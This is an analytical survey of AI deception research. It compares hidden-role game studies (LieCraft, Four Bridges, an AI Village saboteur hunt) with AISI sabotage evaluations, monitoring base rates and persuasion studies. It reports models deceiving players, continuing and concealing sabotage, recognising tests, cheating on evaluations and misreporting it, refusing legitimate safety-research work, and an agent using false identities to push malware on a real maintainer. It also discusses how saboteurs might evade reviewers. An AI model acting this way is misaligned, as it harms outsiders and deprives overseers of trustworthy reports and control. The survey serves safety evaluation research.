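*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) introduces a hidden-role game in which players choose their own side. Five models play three missions. At the start of each mission, every player secretly chooses to be a cooperator or a defector, and the defectors learn what everyone else chose. Players then take turns playing cards that help or harm the mission. The game shuffles the cards before revealing them, so everyone can see how much harm was done but not who did it. After a discussion, the players vote on whether to continue or to stop and accuse someone. Even five cooperators playing as well as possible will play three harmful cards in about 9% of missions through bad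 luck, which gives a defector some cover.

Cooperators earn points for helpful cards and for correctly accusing a defector. Defectors earn points for harmful cards, a few more for choosing the role, and a bonus if they do enough damage and the cooperators identify none of them. Olson and colleagues set the rewards so that a careful lone defector could expect to outscore a cooperator, to make up for the risk of getting caught.

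The same rules come in ten themes, including hospital care, loan underwriting and childcare. The default theme is a fantasy quest. In the hospital theme, defecting means covertly giving some patients priority instead of following fair triage. In one reversed theme, the group is carrying out a crime and defecting means siding with undercover police.

Olson and colleagues use these themes to address an objection based on the "magic circle", the game studies term for a space in which normal social rules don't apply. If a model deceives only because it recognizes such a space, its behavior there may reveal nothing about its behavior elsewhere.

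They ran more than 1,000 games with 12 models. The table shows how often five of them chose to cooperate in selected themes.

| Model | Fantasy | Hospital | Insurance | Financial crisis | Crime (reversed) | Average of all ten themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 74% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 97% | 99% | 90% | 57% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 79% | 95% | 83% | 71% | 78% |
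| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 36% | 100% | 15% | 12% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 29% | 23% | 13% | 16% | 20% |

All 12 models defected at least occasionally, and Olson and colleagues conclude that all of them are "willing to act unethically, conceal their intentions, and outright lie." That conclusion is too strong for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because about nine tenths of its defections were in the fantasy theme and the reversed crime theme, where defecting is arguably the ethical choice. It cooperated essentially every time in the hospital theme.

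The claim about outright lying is also doubtful. In the paper's breakdown of successful deceptive speech, the share of outright falsehoods rounds to 0% for 10 of the 12 models. Most models instead steered the discussion or shifted blame, although blaming an innocent player may often involve a lie.

Gemini 2.5 Flash defected about 80% of the time, with little difference between themes. It may be ready to deceive in any setting, or it may have worked out that the scoring favors defectors. We can't tell which from its role choices alone.

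Results across the themes only partly support the magic-circle objection. Nine of the 12 models cooperated less in the fantasy theme than on average, as one would expect if fantasy made deception seem more acceptable. But Gemma 3 27B cooperated far more in the fantasy theme than in the hospital theme, and across all 12 models cooperation was lower in the financial crisis theme (about 54%) than in the fantasy theme (about 60%). Realistic wording clearly affects what models choose, but it doesn't consistently make them more honest. Even with realistic wording, LieCraft still looks like a game, since every theme has missions, cards and points.

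LieCraft shows that the models most willing to defect are not always the best at it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to defect least often but was the most successful defector, winning nearly half of its games in that role. Gemini 2.5 Flash defected most often and was less effective. Olson and colleagues also tested open models whose tendency to refuse requests had been largely removed. Some of these altered models defected much more often than the originals but were worse at achieving their goals. A model's win rate as a defector is therefore a poor guide to how often it would choose to defect.

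### Deceiving without a traitor role

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) removed the traitor role. Four agents in Minecraft must each choose one of four rooms. Three contain food, and the fourth is a "death room" that costs a point. One agent knows which room is the death room, and the others don't know that anyone knows. An agent alone in a food room gets two points, and two agents who share one get a point each. The informed agent can warn the others and still get a room to itself. But there are only three food rooms for four agents, so it has less competition if another agent picks the death room.

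Eight models from 2026 each played the informed agent 49 times. They acted deceptively in 73% of runs overall, with rates from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. This definition of deception is broad because it includes staying silent. Grok 4.6 mostly stayed silent or went along with a plan that sent someone else to the death room, but Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its runs, which would count as deceptive on most definitions.

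Small changes to the prompt had very uneven effects. Six of the eight models became much more honest when Casey and colleagues told all the agents that one of them knew the location of the death room. Deception fell from 100% to 18% for Opus 5 and from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining deception was more often an outright lie, usually a denial that the agent had the information. By contrast, telling the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal made a substantial difference only for Opus 5, which still deceived in 76% of runs.

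The warning about death should have had a larger effect if the models had given weight to the danger to others. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that a model may give less weight to the consequences of deception in a game than in real use. Their prompt also gives each agent the goal of scoring as many points as possible and describes the informed agent's knowledge as secret. They still expect the results to be relevant outside the game, because real agents also have goals and private information.

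Their best evidence for a link between settings comes from an experiment on an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, in which they shifted the model's internal activations in a direction associated with honesty. Two of them had worked on the earlier study that developed this technique using scenarios in which models report on themselves, and that used it to reduce deception by impostors in Among Us. In Four Bridges, the technique cut the deception rate from 86% to 0% at the highest strength. Some internal feature of the model therefore seems to affect honesty in several settings. But this doesn't mean that models that deceive more in games without the intervention also deceive more at work.

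### Research agents in a simulated AI company

AISI has tested willingness to sabotage more directly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in simulated research jobs at an AI company. They used Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which a second model plays the user and makes up the results of the agent's commands.

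The jobs included producing training data, summarizing experiments and choosing monitors. Some of the research aimed to make a model less inclined to preserve itself or to report suspected wrongdoing to the authorities. In some scenarios, the research would change the same model that was doing the work. This gave the agent a possible motive for sabotage, but nobody told it to sabotage anything.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. An AI grader flagged a small share of runs, but every flagged run that people reviewed was a false alarm, usually because the agent had a reasonable justification for doing something less than ideal.

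Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to help. They objected to the aim of the research, said that a model shouldn't take part in its own training, or wanted more human approval for such far-reaching changes. The purpose of the research affected refusals most. Whether the research would change the agent itself made no overall difference, which is some evidence against self-preservation as the main motive. Sonnet 4.5 also refused a real request from the researchers for help formatting the descriptions of these scenarios.

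A refusal isn't sabotage, because the user knows the work hasn't been done. When these models objected to a task, they tended to do so openly, which is mildly reassuring.

In April 2026, AISI published an update, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, as a blog post and a paper by Kirk, Souly and colleagues. It covered 297 scenarios and four Claude models: Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 Preview (a pre-release version), Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The agents worked without human intervention. Again, none sabotaged the research unprompted. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 Preview almost never refused.

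According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026), a summary on the forum LessWrong, Mythos Preview only partly completed a third of its tasks. It was open about this and left hard-to-reverse steps for a person to carry out.

#### Taking over a sabotaged task

Unprompted sabotage may be too rare to appear in a few hundred runs, so Kirk and colleagues added a continuation test. A version for the sales pipeline would have the agent continue from a record in which it seems to have already decided to discard valid sales and written some of the code to do so. The agent could correct the problem and tell the user, ignore it, or carry on with the sabotage.

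Another model generated the sabotaged records, and the experimenters cut them off at different points, from just after the first harmful act to the end of the job. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7 Preview.

Mythos Preview was also more likely than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to hide what it was doing. AISI looked at cases where the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage. In 65% of these, Mythos Preview discussed sabotage in its private reasoning while presenting the work as benign in its visible output, compared with 5–8% for the other two models.

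The 7% measures how often Mythos Preview continued sabotage that was already under way, not how often it would start. Language models tend to stay consistent with the text they continue, which here already contains a plan to do harm. UK AISI says it's unclear whether models that continue sabotage are also more likely to start it. The test is still relevant to settings where one model takes over another's work. It could understate the problem if a model recognized that it hadn't written the earlier steps and so didn't stay consistent with them, but Kirk and colleagues found that models rarely recognized this.

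### What zero cases in 297 scenarios can rule out

If a model has probability *p* of sabotaging each scenario, and the scenarios are independent, the chance of seeing no sabotage at all in 297 is

(1 − *p*)²⁹⁷

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/297, or 1%, so the approximate 95% upper bound on each model's rate of sabotage is 1%. At that rate, an agent that did 10,000 jobs would sabotage about 100 of them, which isn't negligible for a widely used research agent.

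Even this bound assumes, among other things, that the scenarios are independent samples of the work the model would really do. But AISI built them by combining a limited set of research aims and activities, and according to the LessWrong summary, they drew on only eight codebases. In the extreme case where sabotage depended entirely on the codebase, there would be only eight independent observations, and the upper bound would be about 31%.

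The bound also holds only if the graders would have noticed any sabotage. The human auditors in Shenoy and colleagues' study fully identified a planted flaw about one time in six. If the graders caught sabotage at that rate, the true rate of sabotage could be as high as 6%. AISI's graders probably did better, since they could read the Claude models' reasoning. In the earlier case study, they also had a description of what sabotage would look like in each scenario.

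Finally, the bound assumes that models behave in the simulation as they would in a real job. Souly and colleagues note that a model might sabotage only when it was highly confident it wouldn't get caught. If the scenarios never gave it that confidence, running thousands more like them wouldn't reveal its willingness to sabotage.

### Permitted fiction or recognized tests?

Models deceived freely in games but didn't sabotage simulated research unprompted. Two explanations are possible, and both could be true of the same model. Models may treat games as fiction in which deception is allowed and behave honestly when the work seems real, in which case the game results overstate the danger. Or they may recognize the research scenarios as tests and behave well because they expect someone to check, in which case the research results understate the danger.

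AISI has good evidence that models can recognize its scenarios as tests. Souly and colleagues first checked whether models could recognize the simulation itself, by comparing ordinary coding jobs in the simulation with real sessions by AISI staff. The models could hardly tell them apart, and the best was right only 62% of the time. But they could distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real work, often because the tasks were so sensitive. More realistic files and tools wouldn't solve this, because a request to change an AI system's values may look like a test however realistic the setting is.

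In the April update, all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, and some suggested unprompted that they might be in a test. According to the LessWrong summary, Opus 4.7 Preview mentioned being tested in 21.7% of the runs that gave it a chance to sabotage. It was also the only model that never continued sabotage, but its mentions of testing make that record especially hard to interpret. In the earlier study, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it.

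Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, point out that unprompted mentions of being tested give only a lower bound on how often a model recognizes a test, because it can do so without writing this down. Asking the model to pick out the test probably gives something closer to an upper bound, since a model that answers correctly may not have considered the question while working. Neither measure shows that recognizing a test changed what the model did.

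Ahlqvist and colleagues also tested how making simulated audits more realistic changed models' behavior. Their program drafted several versions of each step, revised them using criticism from a copy of the model under test, and kept the version that looked most like real use. Scores for concerning behavior rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. Sonnet 4.6, for example, more often went along with harm that was part of routine work for a plausible user.

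This is some evidence that models behave better in obvious tests. However, the more realistic audits were also longer and less blunt, and subtle harmful requests may have been harder for Sonnet 4.6 to refuse whether or not it suspected a test.

#### When a model mistakes reality for a simulation

Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. A model may be more careful if it suspects that someone is checking its conduct, but if it thinks the people and systems around it are simulated, it may conclude that it can't cause harm.

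That second belief can also be wrong. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, examined a July 2026 incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized and harmful actions against real people during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation. In its reasoning, it described these people as simulated. When the researchers reran the situation safely, Mythos 5 often continued even when it said, in response to a separate question, that continuing would harm real people. They suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish its task. If so, a model can treat something as fiction because that is convenient, even when nobody has told it that it is playing a game.

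Claude Opus 5 is one of the few models with results from both a game and this kind of test. It deceived in every run of the basic version of Four Bridges. In AISI's new simulated cybersecurity scenarios, it almost never took the most serious kind of unauthorized action, though it often did when it resumed the original incident partway through. This counts against a simple link between deception in games and misconduct elsewhere. But Anthropic's newer models were also better at recognizing that AISI was testing their alignment, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of their improvement was real.

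Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) found a similar mixture of role-play and misconduct in simulated agent jobs. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs across 17 scenarios that gave them an incentive to sabotage. Many of these cases involved excessive role-playing or goal pursuit. They still matter, because an agent that was only playing a part would do the same harm to a real user.

#### Following the prompt

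Much of the gap may exist because models pursue whatever goal their prompt gives them. Four Bridges tells the agents to maximize their score, and LieCraft's scoring favors a careful defector. AISI tells the agent to complete a piece of research. A model that just followed its prompt would deceive the other players and do the research properly, whether or not it believed either situation was real. This doesn't explain the refusals or why some models continued sabotage, but it fits the main results with fewer assumptions about what models believe.

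Deceiving other players to win a game serves the goal the model was given, while sabotaging a user's work goes against it. A model's readiness to deceive in a game might therefore help predict whether it would mislead customers to make a sale for the company using it, but not whether it would damage that company's software.

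## What changes when the deceiver faces an overseer instead of other players?

Crewmates know before the first meeting that two of the seven players are impostors. The company that receives the sales pipeline doesn't know whether the agent is deceptive, and usually has no reason to suspect it. But the company has the program and a record of how the agent wrote it, and can study them for as long as it likes. An overseer can therefore find out what a deceiver did more easily than a crewmate can, but is less likely to look and needs much stronger evidence before acting on a suspicion.

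### How many deceivers to expect

Suppose a detector flags 90% of deceptive cases and 1% of honest ones. In a game with two impostors and five crewmates, it flags 1.8 impostors and 0.05 crewmates on average, so about 97% of its flags are correct. Now suppose the same detector checks an agent that sabotages one run in 10,000. Over 10,000 runs, it flags 0.9 sabotaged runs and about 100 honest ones on average, so only about 0.9% of its flags are correct.

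In both settings, a flag multiplies the odds of guilt by 90 (0.90/0.01). This raises the odds from 2:5 to 36:1 in the game, but only from 1:9,999 to about 1:111 for the agent.

The rate of one in 10,000 is an illustration. AISI saw no sabotage in 297 scenarios, but that result is consistent with a rate as high as 1%. At that rate, almost half of this detector's flags would be correct.

A crew has to vote within a few rounds of talk, but an overseer can check again. If a second detector is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first, its flag multiplies the odds by another factor of 90.

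| Independent flags | Chance of guilt, 2 impostors in 7 players | Chance of guilt, 1 sabotaged run in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 29% | 0.01% |
| One | 97% | 0.9% |
| Two | 99.97% | 45% |
| Three | Over 99.99% | 98.6% |

Three flags would be nearly conclusive, though only about 73% of sabotaged runs would set off all three detectors. Independence is also hard to achieve, because two monitors reading the same record will tend to misinterpret the same odd but innocent step. A second flag therefore usually adds less evidence than the table implies. Running the pipeline on sales records with a known total would be a more independent check.

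Whether to act on a flag also depends on the cost of a mistake. If *p* is the probability of guilt, *L* the loss from leaving a deceiver alone, and *C* the cost of acting against someone innocent, then acting is worthwhile when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

After one flag in the game, voting to eject the player makes sense unless losing a crewmate is at least 36 times as bad as leaving an impostor in play. The two harms are probably closer than that, because a wrong ejection takes the impostors a third of the way to the numbers they need to win, and so does each kill by an impostor left in play. It therefore makes sense for crewmates to vote on fairly weak evidence.

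After one flag on the agent, shutting it down makes sense only if missing real sabotage would do more than 111 times as much harm as a false accusation. That might be true of software that controls a power station, but probably not of a weekly sales report. Unlike a crew in Among Us, which can only eject someone or skip the vote, an overseer can also take less drastic steps, such as reading the record more closely or having another agent repeat the job. These are worthwhile at a much lower probability of guilt.

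Sabotage experiments don't reproduce this low expectation. Shenoy and colleagues' auditors knew that each project had a 50% chance of being sabotaged, so they had far more reason for suspicion than someone reviewing ordinary work.

### The AI Village saboteur hunt

A game played in the AI Village falls between Among Us and covert sabotage. The Village is a public project in which AI agents, each with its own computer and memory, work on shared goals and talk in a group chat. In March 2026, its 12 agents spent just over a week building a role-playing game for web browsers. According to AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026), every agent privately rolled a die each morning, and any agent that rolled a 1 was a saboteur for the day. Saboteurs tried to slip "Easter eggs" into the code, meaning anything a person could recognize as a reference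 to an egg.

The others, called villagers, reviewed the code and could call up to four meetings a day, each with five minutes to discuss and vote. An agent voted out stopped contributing until the next day. At the end of each day, all agents revealed their roles and the saboteurs listed their eggs.

With 12 dice, the villagers could expect an average of two saboteurs a day. But the chance of having none was (5/6)¹², or about 11%, so they couldn't be certain that anyone was guilty.

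In *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, Tekofsky reports that two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each got an egg reference into the game undetected, after earlier attempts had failed. The group caught Claude Haiku 4.5, which had announced its plan in the group chat, as well as Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1.

Sonnet 4.6 at first refused to sabotage, and Sonnet 4.5 also refused the next day. When they drew the saboteur role again, both accepted it without hesitation. Sonnet 4.6 had called its refusal ethical, but Tekofsky thinks this was a rationalization, because a saboteur risked being voted out of building the game. Whatever the reason for the refusals, the reversal suggests that a single refusal is weak evidence of a stable trait.

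The agents could read one another's code, so they didn't have to rely only on what others said. They wrote programs to scan for egg-related words and required two reviewers for every change. When Opus 4.5 defended one of its additions, Gemini 3.1 wasn't persuaded. Talk seems to have helped the saboteurs very little here, but a handful of attempts is too few to establish that.

The most troubling result was a false accusation against GPT-5, which was never a saboteur. GPT-5 had technical problems on the first day and said little, which made the other agents suspicious. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to have found the word "EGG" in the pattern of blank spaces in one of GPT-5's files. Every other agent went along with the accusation, and GPT-5 apologized and left for the rest of the day. Agents that expected saboteurs accepted very poor evidence. A company that treated its software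 agents this way would keep stopping useful work.

AI Digest also published a summary, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and marked as possibly inaccurate, that counts two successful eggs among more than 300 proposed code changes. This ratio makes the defense look stronger than it was, because most of the changes came from villagers who weren't hiding anything. The summary also mentions at least nine egg references that reviewers caught, so a fairer figure would be roughly two successes in 11 or more attempts.

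The sample is tiny and the agents didn't have equal chances. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.2 never drew the saboteur role, and DeepSeek-V3.2 made up one of its die rolls. The reviewers also knew they were looking for eggs and found out every evening what they had missed. Someone reviewing a data pipeline wouldn't know what kind of flaw to look for and would rarely get such feedback.

### False identities and a real maintainer

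In July 2026, an AI agent tried to deceive a reviewer outside any game. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which seven models made 122 attempts at cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the attempts, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single attempt.

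In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent seems to have mistaken the project for part of its challenge, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes. It created false identities and used them to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts. When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, one of the agent's accounts denied it. Another claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

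This exchange closely resembles a meeting in a social deduction game, with an accusation, a denial and a supporting witness. Ahn and colleagues list backing up the other impostor as one of 23 deceptive acts. An impostor needs a partner for this, but the agent could invent its own witness.

The maintainer had better protection than a crewmate because the maintainer could examine the code. The person who suspected malware had opened it inside an isolated environment built for dangerous programs. A project also loses little by turning down a stranger's contribution, and the maintainer didn't have to prove that the stranger meant harm. Even so, AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

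The agent was pursuing the cyber task AISI had given it, and no one had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope, but agents also took unauthorized actions in some runs where the instructions were adequate. These actions weren't sabotage under the definition used for the sabotage tests, because the agent was trying to complete its assignment and the people at risk were outsiders.

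Researchers disagree about how to describe such behavior. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries that talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the human decisions involved. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, stresses that agents from several developers keep choosing unauthorized routes when these look useful. Both points fit the facts, and Mitchell's description also covers the false identities, since manipulating people is an ordinary part of hacking. The incident is good evidence that a model may use deceptive talk when it helps with an assigned task, but much weaker evidence that the model would work against the person who assigned it.

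AISI oversaw this agent and had access to its full record, but nobody was reading the record during the run. The unauthorized behavior began on July 25. AISI discovered it on July 28, when its security staff noticed unusual network traffic, and contained it within about an hour. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in this and similar incidents was a lack of monitoring. The maintainer, who could see only the proposed code and the messages about it, stopped an attack that AISI hadn't yet noticed.

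An overseer with a complete record can review it again after the event. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that after the incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 old transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behavior it might have missed. AISI is also sharing transcripts from the incident with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, for a separate review. Crewmates have no comparable record, since much of what an impostor does happens in rooms where nobody is watching.

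An agent can pressure a reviewer without using a false identity. Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected an autonomous agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack on him to get him to reverse the decision.

### Asking the agent what it did

An overseer can also question an agent directly. In Among Us, players know that an impostor has a strong reason to lie, so they are suspicious of its answers. An overseer might expect more honesty from an agent that is supposed to be helping.

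AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined cybersecurity tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters while staying within set rules. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model broke a rule or went outside the scope of the task to reach its goal. No one had prompted the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that cheating rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

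The models didn't consistently acknowledge the attempted cheating when AISI asked about their conduct, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said it was allowed. AISI notes that this may have been a misunderstanding, so the answers weren't necessarily lies, but they would have misled an overseer who relied on them.

This also matters for Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes, which are used to detect lies when an agent answers "No" after being asked whether it did anything the user hadn't requested. If the agent regards a forbidden shortcut as part of the job, its "No" may be sincere, so the probe would have no lie to detect. Asking about specific actions, such as whether the agent opened a particular file, would probably make this less likely than asking whether it did anything wrong.

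The models' written reasoning didn't reliably reveal the cheating either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no written reasoning in 87% of cheating cases, because it can skip this step. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of unauthorized actions in 40% of cases. AISI found the cheating with a monitor that read both the reasoning and the actions. It had revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms.

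Cheating was also common enough for a monitor's flags to be informative. At the rates AISI measured, about 88% to 94% of flags from the detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would be correct. The measured cheating rates are lower bounds, because AISI's monitor may have missed some cases. A monitor that works well against frequent cheating could still produce mostly false alarms if sabotage is rare.

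#### Questioning many copies

An overseer, unlike a crewmate, can return an agent to an earlier point, change what it knows and see what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues did this with the July incident. They took a summary of Mythos 5's work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it whether the attack would cause harm and whether it was within the scope of the task.

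Once about four facts had been added, Mythos 5 wrote in most runs that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every observed run, even with 16 added facts. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, showed this kind of gap between what they said and what they did. The size of the gap depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. A good answer to a question about harm therefore gives an overseer weak evidence that an agent will avoid the harm while working on a difficult task.

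### How persuasive can an agent be?

An agent can still influence an overseer who has access to the work but relies on the agent's explanation of it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well models persuade people. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy before and after discussing it by text with an AI model or a human persuader. The models moved opinions further than every group of human persuaders did. They moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than 56 elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

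That advantage depended on how much the models wrote and how fast. They normally wrote about 294 words per message and replied in less than a second. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' message length and speed, the models' effect fell from about 14 points to about 10, about the same as that of debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Among the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more checkable claims also changed opinions more, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

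This may help explain why the amount of talk made little difference in Milkowski and Weninger's games, where impostors rarely made factual claims that might have changed the crew's minds.

Listeners in the persuasion experiments were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up correlated only 0.05 with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. An overseer who judged an agent's account by how trustworthy it sounded might do no better.

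Hackenburg and colleagues mention that misaligned AI systems could persuade their auditors, but they didn't test this. Their listeners were online survey participants who discussed policy with a stranger, weren't responsible for checking anything, and had no program or log to compare with the claims. The models were also arguing for a policy, whereas a saboteur would be vouching for its own work. A professional reviewer with access to the code could be much harder to persuade.

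The effects also faded. Among people who answered a follow-up survey 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would do little to protect an overseer, because an agent only has to be convincing until someone approves its pipeline.

An overseer can control how the agent explains itself in ways that crewmates can't, for example by limiting it to a short note or by checking the program before reading any explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that a length limit would weaken a misleading explanation, but it could weaken an honest one too. Checking the program first would avoid that problem but take more of the overseer's time, which companies often use agents to save.

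## Does skill at the game predict skill at sabotage?

No published study seems to have compared the same models' scores on a social deduction game and a covert sabotage test. There are reasons to expect some overlap between the two skills, but much of it could come from general ability. In that case, a model's record as an impostor would add little to what its developer already knew.

### What the two skills could share

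Golechha and Garriga-Alonso use Among Us as a proxy partly because players have to reason under uncertainty and anticipate what others will do. The game also tests more than talk. In the logs the researchers used to test their probes, 77% of actions were something other than speech, such as moving, killing or faking a task.

An impostor has to work out what the other players know. If it killed someone in Electrical, its alibi has to account for anyone who saw it go in. Similarly, an agent sabotaging the sales pipeline has to judge what the user is likely to check. Both have to keep their accounts consistent, the impostor across meetings and the agent between its covering note and its code. Both can also gain from waiting. An impostor may behave innocently until the others trust it, and an agent could do honest work for weeks first.

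However, game software often does part of this for the model. In the Minecraft version, the software makes an impostor check for witnesses before every kill. Mirakhor added a structured memory to his game because players kept referring to rooms they had never visited. The error rate was 64.5% when models summarized events in their own words and 7.8% with the structured memory. A good impostor score in his game is therefore weak evidence that a model can keep its story straight unaided.

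Skill at choosing when to attack may not carry over well either. When Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to attack only when confident of escaping detection, the model chose well on SHADE-Arena and badly on Minimal-LinuxBench. The same system card has separate tests for attacking selectively, deliberately taking an action very rarely, and keeping a password secret, which would be less necessary if one score predicted the others.

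### What else a saboteur needs

In some games, sabotage takes no technical skill. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used six hidden-role games, including Resistance, in which a spy sabotages a mission by secretly playing a fail card. A small model trained for the paper played the card on 98% of missions and won 52 of its 60 games as the spies. The agent with the sales pipeline, by contrast, has to write a program that works, introduce a flaw that has the intended effect, and still deliver totals that look right.

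Doing the main task well may be the easier part of sabotage for a capable model. *RSI Control* (2026) tested whether agents can covertly sabotage the training of other models. Ability varied between models, and agents installed the hidden side task in 36% of 374 runs, usually with little loss of performance on the main task. The performance comparison excludes cases where the side task directly opposed the main one, which would presumably be harder to reconcile.

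The biggest difference between the game and monitored sabotage is probably how much of the deceiver's behavior others can see. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso list partial observability, meaning that each player sees only some of what happens, among the things that make the game demanding. It also protects the impostor, who can kill a player when no one else is there to see it. A monitor in a side-task evaluation can read every command the agent ran, so a saboteur has to make harmful steps look harmless.

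This difference is smaller in practice than it sounds. Auditors of sabotaged research had a detailed log and 90 minutes, and they still missed most of the planted flaws. A saboteur might rely on a reviewer's limited time and expertise much as an impostor relies on crewmates' limited view. Whether being good at one makes a model good at the other has to be tested, because comparing the rules can't settle it.

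### Does training on games carry over?

He et al. tested whether skill learned in hidden-role games transfers to other settings, though they didn't test sabotage. They first trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate turns from games that stronger models had won. Then they used reinforcement learning on three of the six games, with a reward that depended mainly on whether the model's side won. Its opponent in training was always Gemma 3 27B, a larger model from Google. The table shows win rates over all six games, against Gemma and against an opponent the model hadn't played in training.

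| Side played | Opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Gemma 3 27B | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority | Qwen3.8-27B (new) | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden minority | Gemma 3 27B | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden minority | Qwen3.8-27B (new) | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Reinforcement learning helped the majority side about equally against both opponents. It helped the hidden side by 22 points against Gemma but not at all against the new opponent. Each figure comes from 360 games, so a real change of a few points could have gone unnoticed, but not one close to 22 points.

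The model seems to have learned how to beat one opponent, Gemma. Partway through training, 45% of its speeches when playing the hidden side were near-copies of something an opponent had said, compared with 2% before reinforcement learning. If skill at deceiving Gemma doesn't help against another player in the same games, it seems optimistic to expect it to help against a monitor reading code.

This result came from one small model trained against a single opponent, and He and colleagues suggest that more varied opponents might teach deception that transfers better. The gain from imitation did carry over to the new opponent, perhaps because imitation mostly taught the model to play coherently.

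The model's deception also changed in a way that is more relevant to sabotage. When playing on the hidden side, it accused players it knew to be innocent more often (34% of speeches, compared with 22% after imitation) and stated known falsehoods less often (8%, compared with 13%, leaving out one game). He and colleagues interpret this as a preference for claims that the game record can't refute. A saboteur whose overseer has the full record also has reason to avoid claims the overseer can check.

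The change also appeared outside the games, in AI-LieDar, a set of dialogues in which an assistant has an incentive to hide bad news. Outright falsehoods fell from 47% of dialogues after imitation training to 31% after further training, while concealment and equivocation rose from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful dialogues didn't change significantly. This is the study's best evidence for a link between games and ordinary work, since the covering note on a sabotaged pipeline also deceives by omission. But the figures only show a change in how the model deceives, not that it fooled more people.

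### Models with results of both kinds

Hollinsworth and colleagues come closest to combining the two kinds of test, because they train their probes partly on what open models such as Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 said in Among Us. But they don't compare how well each model plays the impostor with how well it commits sabotage.

One could try to combine scores from separate studies instead. At least four Claude models have published results of both kinds.

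| Model | Result in a game | Result in a sabotage test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Among the best impostors in Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's tournament; most successful defector in LieCraft | Underperformed on machine-learning tasks without looking more suspicious than its honest predecessor |
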